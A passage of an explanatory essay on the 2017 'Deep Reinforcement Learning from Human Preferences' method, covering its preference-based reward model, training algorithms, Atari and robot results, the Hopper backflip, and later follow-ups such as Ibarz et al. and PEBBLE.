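The right-hand side does not depend on *t*, so every step in the first clip gets the same push, and every step in the second gets an equal push in the opposite direction. If the person in the example picks the first clip, the push is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, upward for each of its 25 steps and downward for each of the 25 steps in the other clip.

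One comparison doesn't show which moments made the preferred clip better. The reward model learns this over many comparisons, because the same network computes the reward for every step. In Pong, the preferred clip may show the ball drifting across the middle for a second and then passing the opponent. Training on that comparison raises the predicted reward for both. But frames with the ball in the middle appear about as often in rejected clips, where training lowers their reward, so the changes mostly cancel. Frames of the ball passing the opponent appear almost only in preferred clips, so the increases add up.

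The same process gives credit to whatever regularly comes just before a success. Christiano and colleagues suggest that their reward model learned to give positive rewards to all behaviours that typically come before high reward. This may even help the agent by giving it a signal earlier than the true score would.

### An allowance for random answers

Under the basic formula, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap grows. At a gap of 10, a rater should pick the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons. Real people press the wrong key or look away more often than that, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. A random answer favours each clip half the time, so, as Ibarz and colleagues write it out, the adjusted probability is

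$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

The 73 percent in the example becomes 71 percent, and no prediction can go above 95 percent or below 5 percent. For close calls this makes little difference. It matters when a rater contradicts a prediction that the model makes with great confidence:

| Gap between the sums | Cost if the rater picks the lower clip, basic formula | Same, with the allowance |
|---|---|---|
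| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.99 |

Without the allowance for rater error, one rater mistake at a gap of 10 adds as much loss as 32 correct predictions at a gap of 1, and training would distort the reward model to reduce that loss. With the allowance, the loss on a comparison can't exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3. The allowance has an even larger effect on the gradient for each step's predicted reward. When the rater contradicts a confident prediction, the basic formula gives a gradient close to 1 in size. With the allowance, the gradient at a gap of 10 falls below 0.001.

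This protection also weakens valid corrections, because the loss treats every contradiction the same way. If the model is confidently wrong about a pair of clips, the rater's correct answer will have almost no effect. The error then has to be corrected by other comparisons, on which the model is less confident.

Christiano and colleagues assumed the 10 percent figure and don't report measuring the error rate. That figure implies wrong answers on 5 percent of obvious pairs, at the lower end of the 5 to 10 percent error rate that Ibarz and colleagues later found among their raters.

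### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited comparisons would not determine a single reward function. Adding the constant described earlier to the reward at every step does not change the comparison between equally long clips, but it can reverse the task when episodes vary in length.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of an agent on a grid that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there as fast as possible. If every step's reward goes up by 2, the agent gains 1 point per step, and the best policy is to stay away from the goal forever. Raters' answers could not show which of the two reward functions is right.

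The sign of the reward matters because the usual set-up implicitly gives zero reward after an episode ends, as *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) explains for a related family of methods. According to the documentation of imitation, a reward-learning library, an algorithm can solve well-known test tasks such as Mountain Car, or CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. The documentation cites an experiment in which GAIL, the imitation method discussed earlier, reached a third of an expert's performance without seeing any of the expert's demonstrations. By default, the library stops with an error if a user runs the 2017 method on a task with episodes of varying length.

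Christiano and colleagues fixed the constant by shifting the rewards to have an average of zero. They had also removed the early endings, so this choice had no effect on which policy was best. In a task with real endings, it would imply that an average step is exactly as good as having finished, which the raters were never asked about. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* criticises papers that settle the constant this way without discussing what it assumes. It instead fixes the reward after the end at zero and includes some clips that run past the end, so that the comparisons provide information about the constant. The summed-reward model did far worse when the researchers removed those clips from their human data. They call the solution imperfect because people may not regard the time after an ending as having zero value.

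Christiano and colleagues write that because the reward model is only used to compare two sums, "its scale is arbitrary". They rescaled its output to a standard deviation of 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari.

Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but the comparisons still favour one scale over others because the scale affects the formula's predictions. If two clips have reward sums of 2.0 and 1.0, doubling them to 4.0 and 2.0 raises the predicted probability that a person chooses the first clip from 73 to 88 percent. If people choose it 73 percent of the time, the doubled rewards fit their answers worse, and the average loss per comparison rises from 0.58 to 0.66.

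Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that unlimited comparisons determine the scale if raters make errors exactly as the formula describes, but not if raters never make errors. Errors are more common when two clips are close in value, so their frequency shows how close the clips are. Under the paper's assumptions the comparisons also determine the constant, but only because a rater may compare clips of different lengths, including an empty clip. The 2017 raters never compared clips of different lengths. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result relies heavily on the precise form of the errors and on infinite data.

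The synthetic oracle never makes errors, so larger rewards always fit its labels better. The loss on a correct prediction falls from 0.31 at a reward gap of 1 to 0.13 at a gap of 2 and almost nothing at 10, and only the limits the team placed on the network keep the rewards from growing. The remark that the scale is arbitrary therefore holds for the experiments with the oracle. With human raters, however, the scale measures the size of the rewards relative to the raters' unreliability. Two people who want the same thing, one careful and one careless, would produce rewards of different sizes. Christiano and colleagues lost little by discarding this information, since the agent needs to learn what people want, not how consistently they answer. The reinforcement-learning algorithm is still sensitive to the scale, and they note that they could have adjusted its settings instead.

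Rescaling keeps the ratios between rewards, and error-free comparisons don't determine those ratios either. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* illustrates this with a gamble. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The agent should gamble if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. An error-free rater comparing outcomes gives the same answers in both cases, preferring winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, although the best policies differ. The raters' errors could in principle supply the missing information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates the theory that if people err as the formula describes and see everything that happens, their choices determine the total reward of every sequence up to a constant, which is enough to determine the best policy. In practice, a few thousand comparisons, hardly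 any of them repeated, contain far less information than the theory assumes.

### Two networks with little data

For the robot tasks, the reward model was a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. For Atari, its input was the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, the same input the policy received. The frames went through four successive convolutional layers, which scan the picture for local patterns. Each layer had 16 filters, with filter widths of 7, 5, 3 and 3 respectively. A layer of 64 units followed, and then a single output, the reward.

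These layer sizes imply at least 64,000 adjustable weights in the Atari model, which the team had to fit with only 5,500 comparisons, each providing at most one bit of information. Such a network can easily overfit, memorising the labels it has seen and predicting new ones badly. An overfitted reward model would guide the agent poorly, because the agent spends nearly all of its time in situations that no rater has judged.

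As the first of several precautions, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and averaged their outputs, an arrangement called an ensemble. The program drew each model's training set at random from the database of comparisons, with replacement, so some comparisons appeared more than once and others not at all. This is called bootstrapping. The models end up agreeing where the data are plentiful and differing where they are scarce. The program also normalised each model's output separately before averaging, so that a model producing larger numbers would not dominate the average.

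The team also held out 1/e of the data, about 37 percent, as a validation set for each model, which is a large share when labels are scarce. The paper gives no reason for this fraction, but it may come from bootstrapping, since a bootstrap sample from a large database leaves out about 1/e of the data on average. Ibarz and colleagues held out the same fraction even though they trained only one model.

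A second precaution was ℓ₂ regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss and so discourages the network from fitting every quirk of its data. The right strength for the penalty is hard to choose, especially when the database keeps growing during training, so the program adjusted it automatically to keep the loss on the validation set between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. If the training loss is 0.40, for example, the validation loss should be between 0.44 and 0.60. The penalty goes up if the validation loss is above that range, which is a sign of memorising, and down if it is below, since the network can then fit the data more closely. In the version that Ibarz and colleagues describe, the penalty changes by 0.1 percent at each training step, so about 700 steps in one direction double or halve it.

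For Atari, the team added dropout, which switches off a random half of a layer's outputs at each training step so that the network can't rely on any one of them. They also added batch normalisation, which keeps each layer's outputs in a similar range. The Atari model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels instead of the whole database, because the agent reaches new situations as it improves and the researchers wanted new labels to count for enough even when there were many old ones.

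### Choosing which clips to show

The program also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show raters. For every pair a rater would see, it drew ten candidate pairs from the agent's recent behaviour. Each of the three models predicted the probability that a person would prefer the first clip, and the program chose the pairs for which these predictions varied most.

The program selects pairs on which the models disagree, and these are not always the closest calls. If all three models predict 50 percent, they rate the clips about equally good, and the program passes over the pair. If they predict 10, 50 and 90 percent, the average is also 50 percent, but at least two of the models must be wrong, and a person's answer will help correct them.

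Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation. Ideally, they write, the program would estimate how much the answer to each possible question would be expected to improve the result. Variance does not measure that, because three models may disagree about a strange clip that the agent will never produce again, and asking about it wastes a rater's time. Three is also a small number of models for estimating disagreement.

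### Removing the parts one at a time

According to the paper, the ensemble, the regularisation and the allowance for random answers helped in early experiments. The team also used the synthetic oracle to test changes to the method one at a time, and three of those tests concern the parts described here.

- In "random queries", the program picked pairs of clips at random and kept the ensemble.
- In "no ensemble", there was one reward model. The program also had to pick pairs at random, because a single model can't disagree with itself.
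- In "no regularization", the team removed the ℓ₂ penalty and relied on dropout alone.

On some tasks, picking the pairs of clips that the ensemble of reward models disagreed on most made the agent perform worse than picking pairs at random. The paper doesn't explain why. Picking by disagreement may concentrate the labels on unusual clips and leave the reward models with fewer examples of ordinary behaviour, though the team did not test this.

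Christiano and colleagues give learning curves for each task with the ensemble or the regularisation removed, but the text doesn't say how much either part helped. It concentrates on the tests with larger or stranger effects, such as collecting all the comparisons at the start. Removing the ensemble also changes how clips are chosen, so the fair comparison is with "random queries" rather than the full system. Each curve averages only a few runs. Because the oracle makes no mistakes, the tests can't show how well regularisation protects against wrong labels, which is one of the main reasons to use it with human raters. The paper doesn't test the 10 percent allowance, and a test with this oracle would have revealed little about its value.

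In their 2018 work on Atari, Ibarz and colleagues, including Leike, Legg and Amodei from the 2017 team, dropped the ensemble and stopped choosing clips by disagreement. They found that choosing clips by the ensemble's uncertainty estimates did no better than choosing them at random, and that the ensemble slowed updates to the reward model. They kept the formula, the loss, the 10 percent allowance and the adaptive penalty.

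## Training the policy on a reward that keeps changing

The reward model in the 2017 system starts out random and keeps changing as it fits new comparisons, so an agent could play the same rally in Pong twice, an hour apart, and collect different rewards. Researchers call such a problem non-stationary. It violates the usual assumption of reinforcement-learning algorithms that the same action in the same situation earns the same reward throughout training.

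The agent causes part of the change in its reward. As it improves, it reaches new situations, and people judge clips of them. The reward model changes to fit those judgements, and the agent then has to adapt to the new rewards.

Many algorithms also estimate the value of each situation, meaning the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from there on. These estimates go out of date when the rewards change, and even a tiny change can matter. Suppose the agent's play has improved, so that the program subtracts an extra 0.01 from every reward to keep the average at zero. With the Atari discount factor of 0.99, the loss adds up to

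$$0.01 \times (1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.01}{1 - 0.99} = 1$$

Every value estimate is now too high by 1, which is twenty times the standard deviation of the Atari rewards. The best policy is the same as before, but the value network has to be trained to correct its estimates.

### Why the team chose policy gradients

Once the reward model supplies the rewards, any reinforcement-learning algorithm suited to the task can train the policy. Christiano and colleagues wanted one that was robust to changing rewards, so they chose policy-gradient methods. They don't argue for this choice at length, but they cite GAIL, the imitation method discussed earlier, as a precedent. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) built GAIL on an algorithm that repeatedly fits a cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) to the current policy's behaviour and then improves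 the policy a little against that cost.

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters θ directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, A(s,a) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

*A* is the advantage, the quantity that COACH replaced with human feedback, and α sets the size of the update. The update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

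The main alternative, Q-learning, estimates the value of every available action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that in the basic version a reward directly changes only the estimate for the action that led to it. Estimates for earlier actions change indirectly, so a change in the reward model would take many updates to spread. Q-learning programs also commonly learn from a replay memory, a store of past steps. If the program stored rewards with the steps, many of those rewards would come from an outdated reward model. The policy-gradient algorithms of 2017 instead learned from what the current policy had just done.

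These algorithms also estimate values to calculate the advantage. But if an outdated estimate shifts the advantage of every action in a situation by the same amount, the errors cancel on average, so they make learning noisier without favouring any one action.

### TRPO limits how far the policy can move

For the robots, the team used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman, Levine and colleagues designed in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) to decide how far to move the policy in one update. TRPO uses the old policy's experience to estimate how well a new policy would do. This works for very small changes, but the estimate doesn't account for the different states that a policy will visit after it has changed a lot. A step that is too large can ruin a good policy, and the next batch of experience then comes from the ruined one.

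Schulman and colleagues proved a lower limit on the new policy's true performance η:

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C \cdot D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_{\text{new}}), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

*L* is the estimated performance, and ε is the size of the largest advantage. The KL divergence, *D*, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The formula uses the value of *D* in the state where the two policies differ most. An update that maximizes the right-hand side can never make the policy worse.

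The trouble is the size of *C*. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Christiano and colleagues used for the robots, *C* is about 159,000 times ε, so the policy would barely move at each update. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a fixed limit δ on the average KL divergence:

$$\text{maximise } \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\, A_{\text{old}}(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \overline{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_{\text{new}}) \le \delta$$

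At each update, the program runs the current policy, estimates how good its actions were, and calculates a direction for changing the parameters. It then searches along that direction for a step that improves the objective and stays within the limit. Schulman and colleagues set δ to 0.01 in all their experiments. If a policy chooses the force on a joint from a bell curve of fixed width, that limit lets the centre of the curve move by about 0.14 standard deviations per update.

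The guarantee no longer strictly holds, but TRPO worked well on the kind of task the 2017 team had in mind. When Schulman and colleagues tested it on the simulated robots Swimmer, Hopper and Walker, it learned to move all three forward. A closely related method that used a fixed penalty instead of the limit never learned to move Hopper or Walker forward. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which describes a method for training language models, still starts from the same bound.

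Small steps may also help when the reward keeps changing, because the policy can't change much under one faulty version of the reward model before the next version replaces it. Christiano and colleagues don't make this argument. Ho and Ermon say that the algorithm they built on "relies crucially" on the TRPO step, but for a different reason: limiting the step size keeps noisy gradient estimates from changing the policy too much.

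### A2C plays sixteen games at once

For Atari, the team used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a version of the A3C algorithm that Mnih and colleagues had introduced the year before. Consecutive frames of a game are very similar, and training a network on them in order tends to make it unstable. A replay memory solves this by mixing steps from different times. A3C instead runs several copies of the game in parallel. The copies are in different situations at any moment, so each update uses experience that is varied but still recent.

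In A3C each copy updates the shared network whenever it is ready, while A2C waits for all the copies to finish a short stretch of play and then averages their results into one update. OpenAI released its own A2C code in August 2017 and found that it performed better than its asynchronous versions and made better use of graphics cards. Christiano and colleagues ran 16 copies for five steps each, so the network learned from 80 steps in each update.

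The network has two outputs, one for the policy (the "actor") and one for the value of the current situation (the "critic"). The program uses both the rewards and the value estimates to calculate the advantage of the first action in a five-step stretch:

$$A = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \gamma^4 r_4 + \gamma^5 V(s_5) - V(s_0)$$

Suppose the critic estimates a value of 0.30 at the start of five steps, the agent earns a reward of 0.10 on the third step and nothing on the others, and the critic estimates 0.35 at the end. After discounting, the advantage is 0.098 + 0.333 − 0.300 = 0.131, so the update makes the first action more likely. Five steps last only a third of a second in these games, and A2C relies on the critic's estimate for all later rewards. Its updates can therefore use outdated values when the reward model changes.

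### Exploration and the size of the rewards

Christiano and colleagues mostly kept settings that already worked on ordinary tasks with a fixed reward. The settings that matter most for a changing reward were:

| | Robots | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | TRPO | A2C |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 (0.001 for Swimmer) | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation of rewards | 1 | 0.05 |
| Comparisons from an untrained policy | 25 percent | 500 |
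| Rate of new comparisons after *T* steps, in proportion to | 2 million / (*T* + 2 million) | 5 million / (*T* + 5 million) |

Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences reports adjusting only one setting of the two algorithms, the entropy bonus for TRPO. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are across the available actions, and the bonus gives the agent a small reward for keeping them spread out. TRPO normally relies on its step limit for exploration, since a policy that changes slowly keeps trying alternatives for a while. But a policy that has settled on one way of moving rarely tries anything else, so if the reward model then changes, the agent may never discover that another way now earns more reward. A2C already included an entropy bonus, which Mnih and colleagues had found discouraged the policy from settling too early on a poor strategy.

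The entropy bonus is also one reason the size of the rewards matters. Doubling every reward doubles the advantages but leaves the bonus unchanged, so the agent explores less. The learning rate is another reason, because larger rewards produce larger updates. Christiano and colleagues scaled the Atari rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05 so that they could keep the parameters they used for the real score. They don't explain the number, but a game that gives one point every 400 steps, or about every 27 seconds, has rewards with that standard deviation.

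Ibarz and colleagues tested the 0.05 value in their 2018 follow-up and kept it, reporting that it was important for stable training. They recalculated the normalisation every 100,000 steps. They also tried a version of Q-learning that should have been less sensitive to the size of rewards, but couldn't get it to train stably.

### When to ask for comparisons

At the start of training, the reward model is random, and an agent that trains on it might learn a bad policy that it can't unlearn. The team therefore first collected some comparisons on clips from an untrained policy. For a robot task with 700 comparisons, these made up 25 percent, or 175. On Atari, the team also trained the reward model for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, on the first 500 comparisons before the agent began to learn. The reward model therefore processed 100,000 comparisons before the main run. During the main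 run it typically processed one comparison for every ten steps the agent took, so it would have needed a million steps to process that many.

After that, the program asked for comparisons less often as training went on. On Atari, the rate of requests halved by 5 million steps and fell to a tenth of its starting value by 45 million. This schedule balances the need for early comparisons, which give the agent a good reward model from the beginning, with the need for later ones, which train the reward model on the new situations that a better agent reaches. Runs with human raters followed the schedule only approximately.

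The Atari reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons. If the team kept to its labeling schedule, this limit took effect after roughly 10 million of the 50 million steps, and the last comparisons from the untrained policy dropped out at around 15 million. Because people made most comparisons early, the final reward model was still training on clips from an agent that had played only 7 or 8 million steps. Ibarz and colleagues instead trained on every comparison.

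### Replacing the algorithm

Ibarz and colleagues also replaced the policy-gradient algorithm with DQN, a kind of method the 2017 team had avoided. DQN is a deep network that learns by Q-learning from a replay memory, and they added several later improvements. The memory held the last million steps of play, and they updated the reward model every 100,000 steps, so stored rewards could have been up to ten versions out of date. To prevent this, they stored the steps without rewards and used the current reward model to score each batch drawn from the memory. They don't report a test with stored rewards, so it is unclear how much this helped.

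They also trained the reward model more heavily, on about one comparison for every step the agent took, ten times the typical rate in 2017. When they had the policy and the reward model share part of one network, training became unstable.

Most of their experiments also used demonstrations by an expert player, but they ran DQN without demonstrations as well and compared its scores with those of the 2017 agent:

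| Game | DQN, 6,800 comparisons | DQN, 3,400 comparisons | 2017 agent, 5,500 comparisons | 2017 agent, 3,300 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

DQN did far better on Enduro and Breakout, and the 2017 agent did far better on BeamRider. They did about equally well on Pong and Seaquest. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that reward learning works with "comparable success" for two very different algorithms. This supports the 2017 decision to keep the reward model separate from the algorithm that trains the policy. It also shows that Q-learning can work with a changing reward.

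The scores are less useful for judging which algorithm works better with learned rewards. The zeros in Enduro probably come from runs with the synthetic oracle, since the 2017 agent did learn the game from human comparisons. A3C does poorly on Enduro even when it trains on the real score, because an agent that acts at random hardly ever overtakes a car. The gap in that game therefore mainly reflects how well each algorithm explores. The number of comparisons also differs between the two agents, and DQN scored higher on BeamRider and Q*bert with half as many comparisons, which suggests a lot of variation between runs.

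### RL-Teacher and PPO

OpenAI released RL-Teacher, its public version of the system, in August 2017. It also let users choose the algorithm, and according to OpenAI it included three algorithms, including proximal policy optimization (PPO). *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes PPO as a variant of TRPO that replaces the strict limit on the KL divergence with either a penalty or a clipping rule. Both discourage the new policy from making an action much more or much less likely than it was under the old one. OpenAI later used PPO with a KL penalty to train language models on human preferences.

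OpenAI's example command for RL-Teacher trains the Reacher arm with a human rater. It collects 175 comparisons before training starts, the same number as for the robots in the paper. The installation notes in *rl-teacher*, a copy of the code, recommend first training an agent on the programmed reward without human feedback. If that fails, the problem is in the simulator or the agent, not the reward model.

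### Rebuilding the system from scratch

Faults can be hard to find once all the parts are running together. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Matthew Rahtz describes a problem that took him a couple of months to solve. His program fed the game's images into two training processes, one for the policy and one for the reward model, and he had forgotten to normalise the images for the reward model. The reward model still predicted preferences accurately, so nothing seemed wrong there. He found the error almost by accident, after training improved when he gave the model the differences between frames. When he looked into why, he realised that this removed the background, which pointed to a problem with normalisation.

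A second fault in Rahtz's program was that it applied dropout separately to the two clips in a comparison, switching off different parts of the network for each. When he corrected this, training stopped working, although the reward model's accuracy looked the same as before. In both cases, accuracy on comparisons was a poor guide to whether an agent could learn from the rewards.

Rahtz's agents learned to move a dot to the centre of a square and to play Pong, both from synthetic preferences, and to keep level with other cars in Enduro from his own comparisons. His system was simpler than the paper's, with a single reward model and no adaptive penalty on its weights. He also asked for comparisons at a constant rate, so the decaying schedule was not essential, at least on these tasks.

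The dot was the simplest of the three tasks, but it was the one where his settings worked only one time in three. He had expected the project to take about three months, but it took eight. Getting the system to work on the simple task took four times as long as writing the first version of the code. He spent $850 on computing, which paid for about 440 GPU-hours and 7,700 CPU-hours. Each Pong run took ten hours with 16 parallel copies of the game and cost about $5, and he needed three runs to test each change.

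## What the agents learned: benchmark tasks and the backflip

Christiano and colleagues wanted agents that never saw the score to do nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning agents that did. For each of the fifteen standard tasks, they plotted the true reward over the course of training for agents that learned from people's comparisons, the synthetic oracle's comparisons, or the true reward itself.

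### Eight simulated robots

The eight tasks were the pendulum, a double pendulum, Reacher, Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant. People made 700 comparisons for each task, and the oracle made 350, 700 or 1,400.

With 700 comparisons, the agents' average performance nearly matched that of reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight tasks, but training was less stable and varied more from run to run.

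With 1,400 comparisons from the oracle, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is odd, because the oracle's answers all come from that same reward and show only which of two clips scored higher. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was slightly better shaped, since it also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes just before success, but they did not test this. They also describe adding an entropy bonus to TRPO when the agent learned from the reward model. If the agents with the true reward trained without that bonus, extra exploration may explain part of the difference.

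Human comparisons ranged from half as effective as the oracle's to equally effective, depending on the task. In the worst case, an agent learned about as much from 700 human comparisons as from 350 by the oracle.

Ant was the exception. The agent that learned from people did significantly better than the agents that learned from the oracle. The contractors' instructions put standing upright ahead of speed. The programmed reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. The human and oracle feedback therefore followed different standards, and the result mainly shows that putting standing first is a good way to teach a four-legged robot to run. An oracle that also put standing first might have worked equally well, but the team doesn't report trying one.

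### Seven Atari games

People made 5,500 comparisons for each game. The paper lists the oracle's comparison counts for Atari as 350, 700 and 1,400, the same as for the robots, but then discusses agents trained on 3,300 oracle comparisons. The listed counts are probably a mistake.

The agents had more trouble here than on the robots. With the oracle's comparisons, the results were:

- **BeamRider and Pong:** the agents matched or came close to agents trained on the real score, even with 3,300 comparisons.
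- **Seaquest and Q\*bert:** they ended near the level of agents trained on the real score, but learned more slowly.
- **Space Invaders and Breakout:** they never caught up, but they did improve substantially. They often passed the first level of Space Invaders, and they scored about 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough comparisons.
- **Enduro:** they had great difficulty learning the game, as did A3C with the real score.

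On most games, human comparisons worked as well as the same number of comparisons from the oracle, or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human comparisons worked about as well as 3,300 from the oracle, or 40 percent fewer. Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons: raters made mistakes, different contractors judged the same run by different standards, and the labels arrived in bursts. They thought better organisation could fix the last two.

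Human feedback did worst relative to the oracle on Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours while avoiding enemies and the edge. The agent taught by people never finished the first level, and the team suspected the short clips were the cause. The oracle's agents learned to play well from clips of the same length, so the clips must have contained enough information to learn from, but people probably could not pick it out. In 1.7 seconds the character makes only a few hops, and a rater may not notice which of them changed a block's colour.

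In Enduro, human feedback worked better than the oracle's. Because random steering hardly ever overtakes a car, the real score gives an agent little to learn from. The raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, so an agent could learn first to get closer to the cars ahead and later to pass them. The agent trained on human feedback outperformed A3C trained on the real score and did about as well as DQN.

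DeepMind's announcement describes these results somewhat differently. Leike and colleagues write that in "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout it failed to work at all". For Q\*bert, this fits the agent taught by people but not the ones taught by the oracle. For Breakout, it is harder to reconcile with the paper, which describes substantial improvement and mentions no separate failure with human raters. The announcement also calls the Enduro result superhuman, and OpenAI claimed "sometimes superhuman performance" across its tests, but the paper compares its agents with other algorithms and gives no scores for human players. The paper is the better guide because it distinguishes the two sources of comparisons and shows the learning curves.

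OpenAI also published animations of the games with a bar showing the model's predicted reward at each moment. According to the announcement, the agents had learned to value oxygen in Seaquest, to anticipate points in Breakout and Pong, and to recover from crashes in Enduro. These are the developers' interpretations of a few selected videos. The following year, Ibarz and colleagues found that an agent in Seaquest may not come up for air even when its reward model assigns value to oxygen.

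### The backflip

All fifteen of these tasks already had a score. The method was meant for tasks without one, so the authors also taught agents three behaviours that no benchmark rewards. They kept the same settings and did the rating themselves.

The best-known behavior the agents learned is a backflip by the one-legged Hopper robot. One of the team watched pairs of 1.5-second clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could consistently flip backwards, land upright and do it again. The rating took less than an hour, an average of under four seconds per comparison. Meanwhile, the agent gathered about 70 hours of experience in a simulator that ran much faster than real time.

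DeepMind's announcement made teaching the backflip sound easier than it was. It said that 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert could be enough in some cases, and gave backflips as an example of what the system could learn. But the person who rated the backflip clips was an author of the paper, and making 900 comparisons in 30 minutes would leave two seconds for each pair of clips.

For tasks without a score, such as the backflip, Christiano and colleagues state a goal in ordinary language, have a person judge the agent against it, and present videos of the result. They don't report how often the flip succeeded, how many training runs they tried, or whether anyone outside the team judged the videos. The video shows that the robot can do a backflip, but not how reliable the training was.

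The paper says that it is "unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function" for these behaviours. For the backflip, that is too strong. OpenAI published a reward formula of its own, which took two hours to write and which also taught Hopper to flip. In mathematical notation it is

$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,b)$$

Here ω is the body's backward rotation speed, *h* is its height, and *b* is its backward speed. *p* is the sum, over the three joints, of the torque at each joint times the speed at which it is turning, so it is large when the robot pushes hard in the direction its joints are already moving.

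Because ω multiplies everything else, a robot that isn't rotating earns nothing. The terms in brackets make some rotations worth more than others. If *p* and *b* are zero, a robot turning at a height of 1.5 earns 26 percent more than one turning equally fast at a height of 0.5 (1.45 against 1.15). The formula has no term for landing upright, which matters only because a robot that crashes has trouble rotating again.

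OpenAI reported that the robot trained with this formula succeeded, but its flip was much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons. This is believable, because a rater can mark down an ugly landing without having to define what makes it ugly. But the evidence is one animation of each flip, and the people who judged them had built the system. It supports only a weaker claim, that for this task, comparing clips took less than half as long as writing a formula, didn't require knowing which of the robot's eleven observations measures rotation, and gave a result that its developers preferred.

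Later work on similar tasks supports the idea that formulas miss things people care about. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a drone to perform aerobatic manoeuvres. Hand-written rewards agreed with human judgement only 60.7 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for a coin toss. The 220-gram drone learned in simulation and then flew continuous loops and a vertical figure of eight in the real world.

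### Running on one leg and keeping level with traffic

The team taught Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, to move forward on one leg. This took 800 comparisons and less than an hour of rating. The evidence for this behavior, as for the backflip, is a video.

In the third behaviour, an agent playing Enduro learned to drive level with the other cars, from about 1,300 comparisons and four million frames of play. It stayed almost exactly even with moving cars for a substantial part of each episode, but changes in the background confused it. Enduro's scenery changes during the race, and a reward model that works from pixels may not recognise the same traffic against a new background. Of the three behaviours, Matthew Rahtz reproduced only this one in his rebuilt system, again acting as the rater himself.

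### How much one run can show

Each curve for an agent taught by people comes from a single training run. The oracle's curves average five runs for the robots and three for the games. Results vary so much from run to run that one good or bad result may be luck.

It is fairly safe to conclude that human answers were usually a little less useful than the oracle's, because the same pattern appeared on most of the fifteen tasks. The Enduro result is also unlikely to be due to chance, since the agent trained on human answers learned to do something that the oracle-trained agents barely managed. The advantage of human answers on Ant is less certain. The explanation for it makes sense, but the estimate of its size comes from comparing one run with an average of five.

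The rating process is a second limitation. An author rated Reacher and Cheetah, and one contractor disturbed the Hopper run by not keeping to the schedule. Contractors followed the plan on the other five robot tasks, two of them pendulum tasks. The team included the simpler pendulum mainly because it resembled the problems in earlier research.

The paper set out to solve tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not demonstrate it, and to let non-experts do the teaching. It provides evidence for each goal but not for both at once, because contractors taught only tasks that already had a score, and the authors taught the tasks without one.

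### Fewer comparisons since 2017

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) made two main changes to the 2017 method and taught Hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons instead of 900.

The first was to let the agent explore before anyone judged it. The 2017 team's first comparisons came from an untrained policy, whose clips are hard to tell apart because the robot hardly does anything coherent. PEBBLE's agent first spends 10,000 steps earning a reward for variety:

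$$r = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

where *s* is the agent's current state and *s^k* is its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the states it has already visited. The reward is high when the agent is far from anything familiar. By the time a person starts comparing clips, the robot is moving in many different ways and the answers are more informative.

The second change was to use soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience. PEBBLE recalculates every stored reward each time the reward model changes, much as Ibarz and colleagues had kept rewards current for DQN. In Lee and colleagues' tests on a four-legged robot, recalculating improved performance significantly, and the early exploration improved it further.

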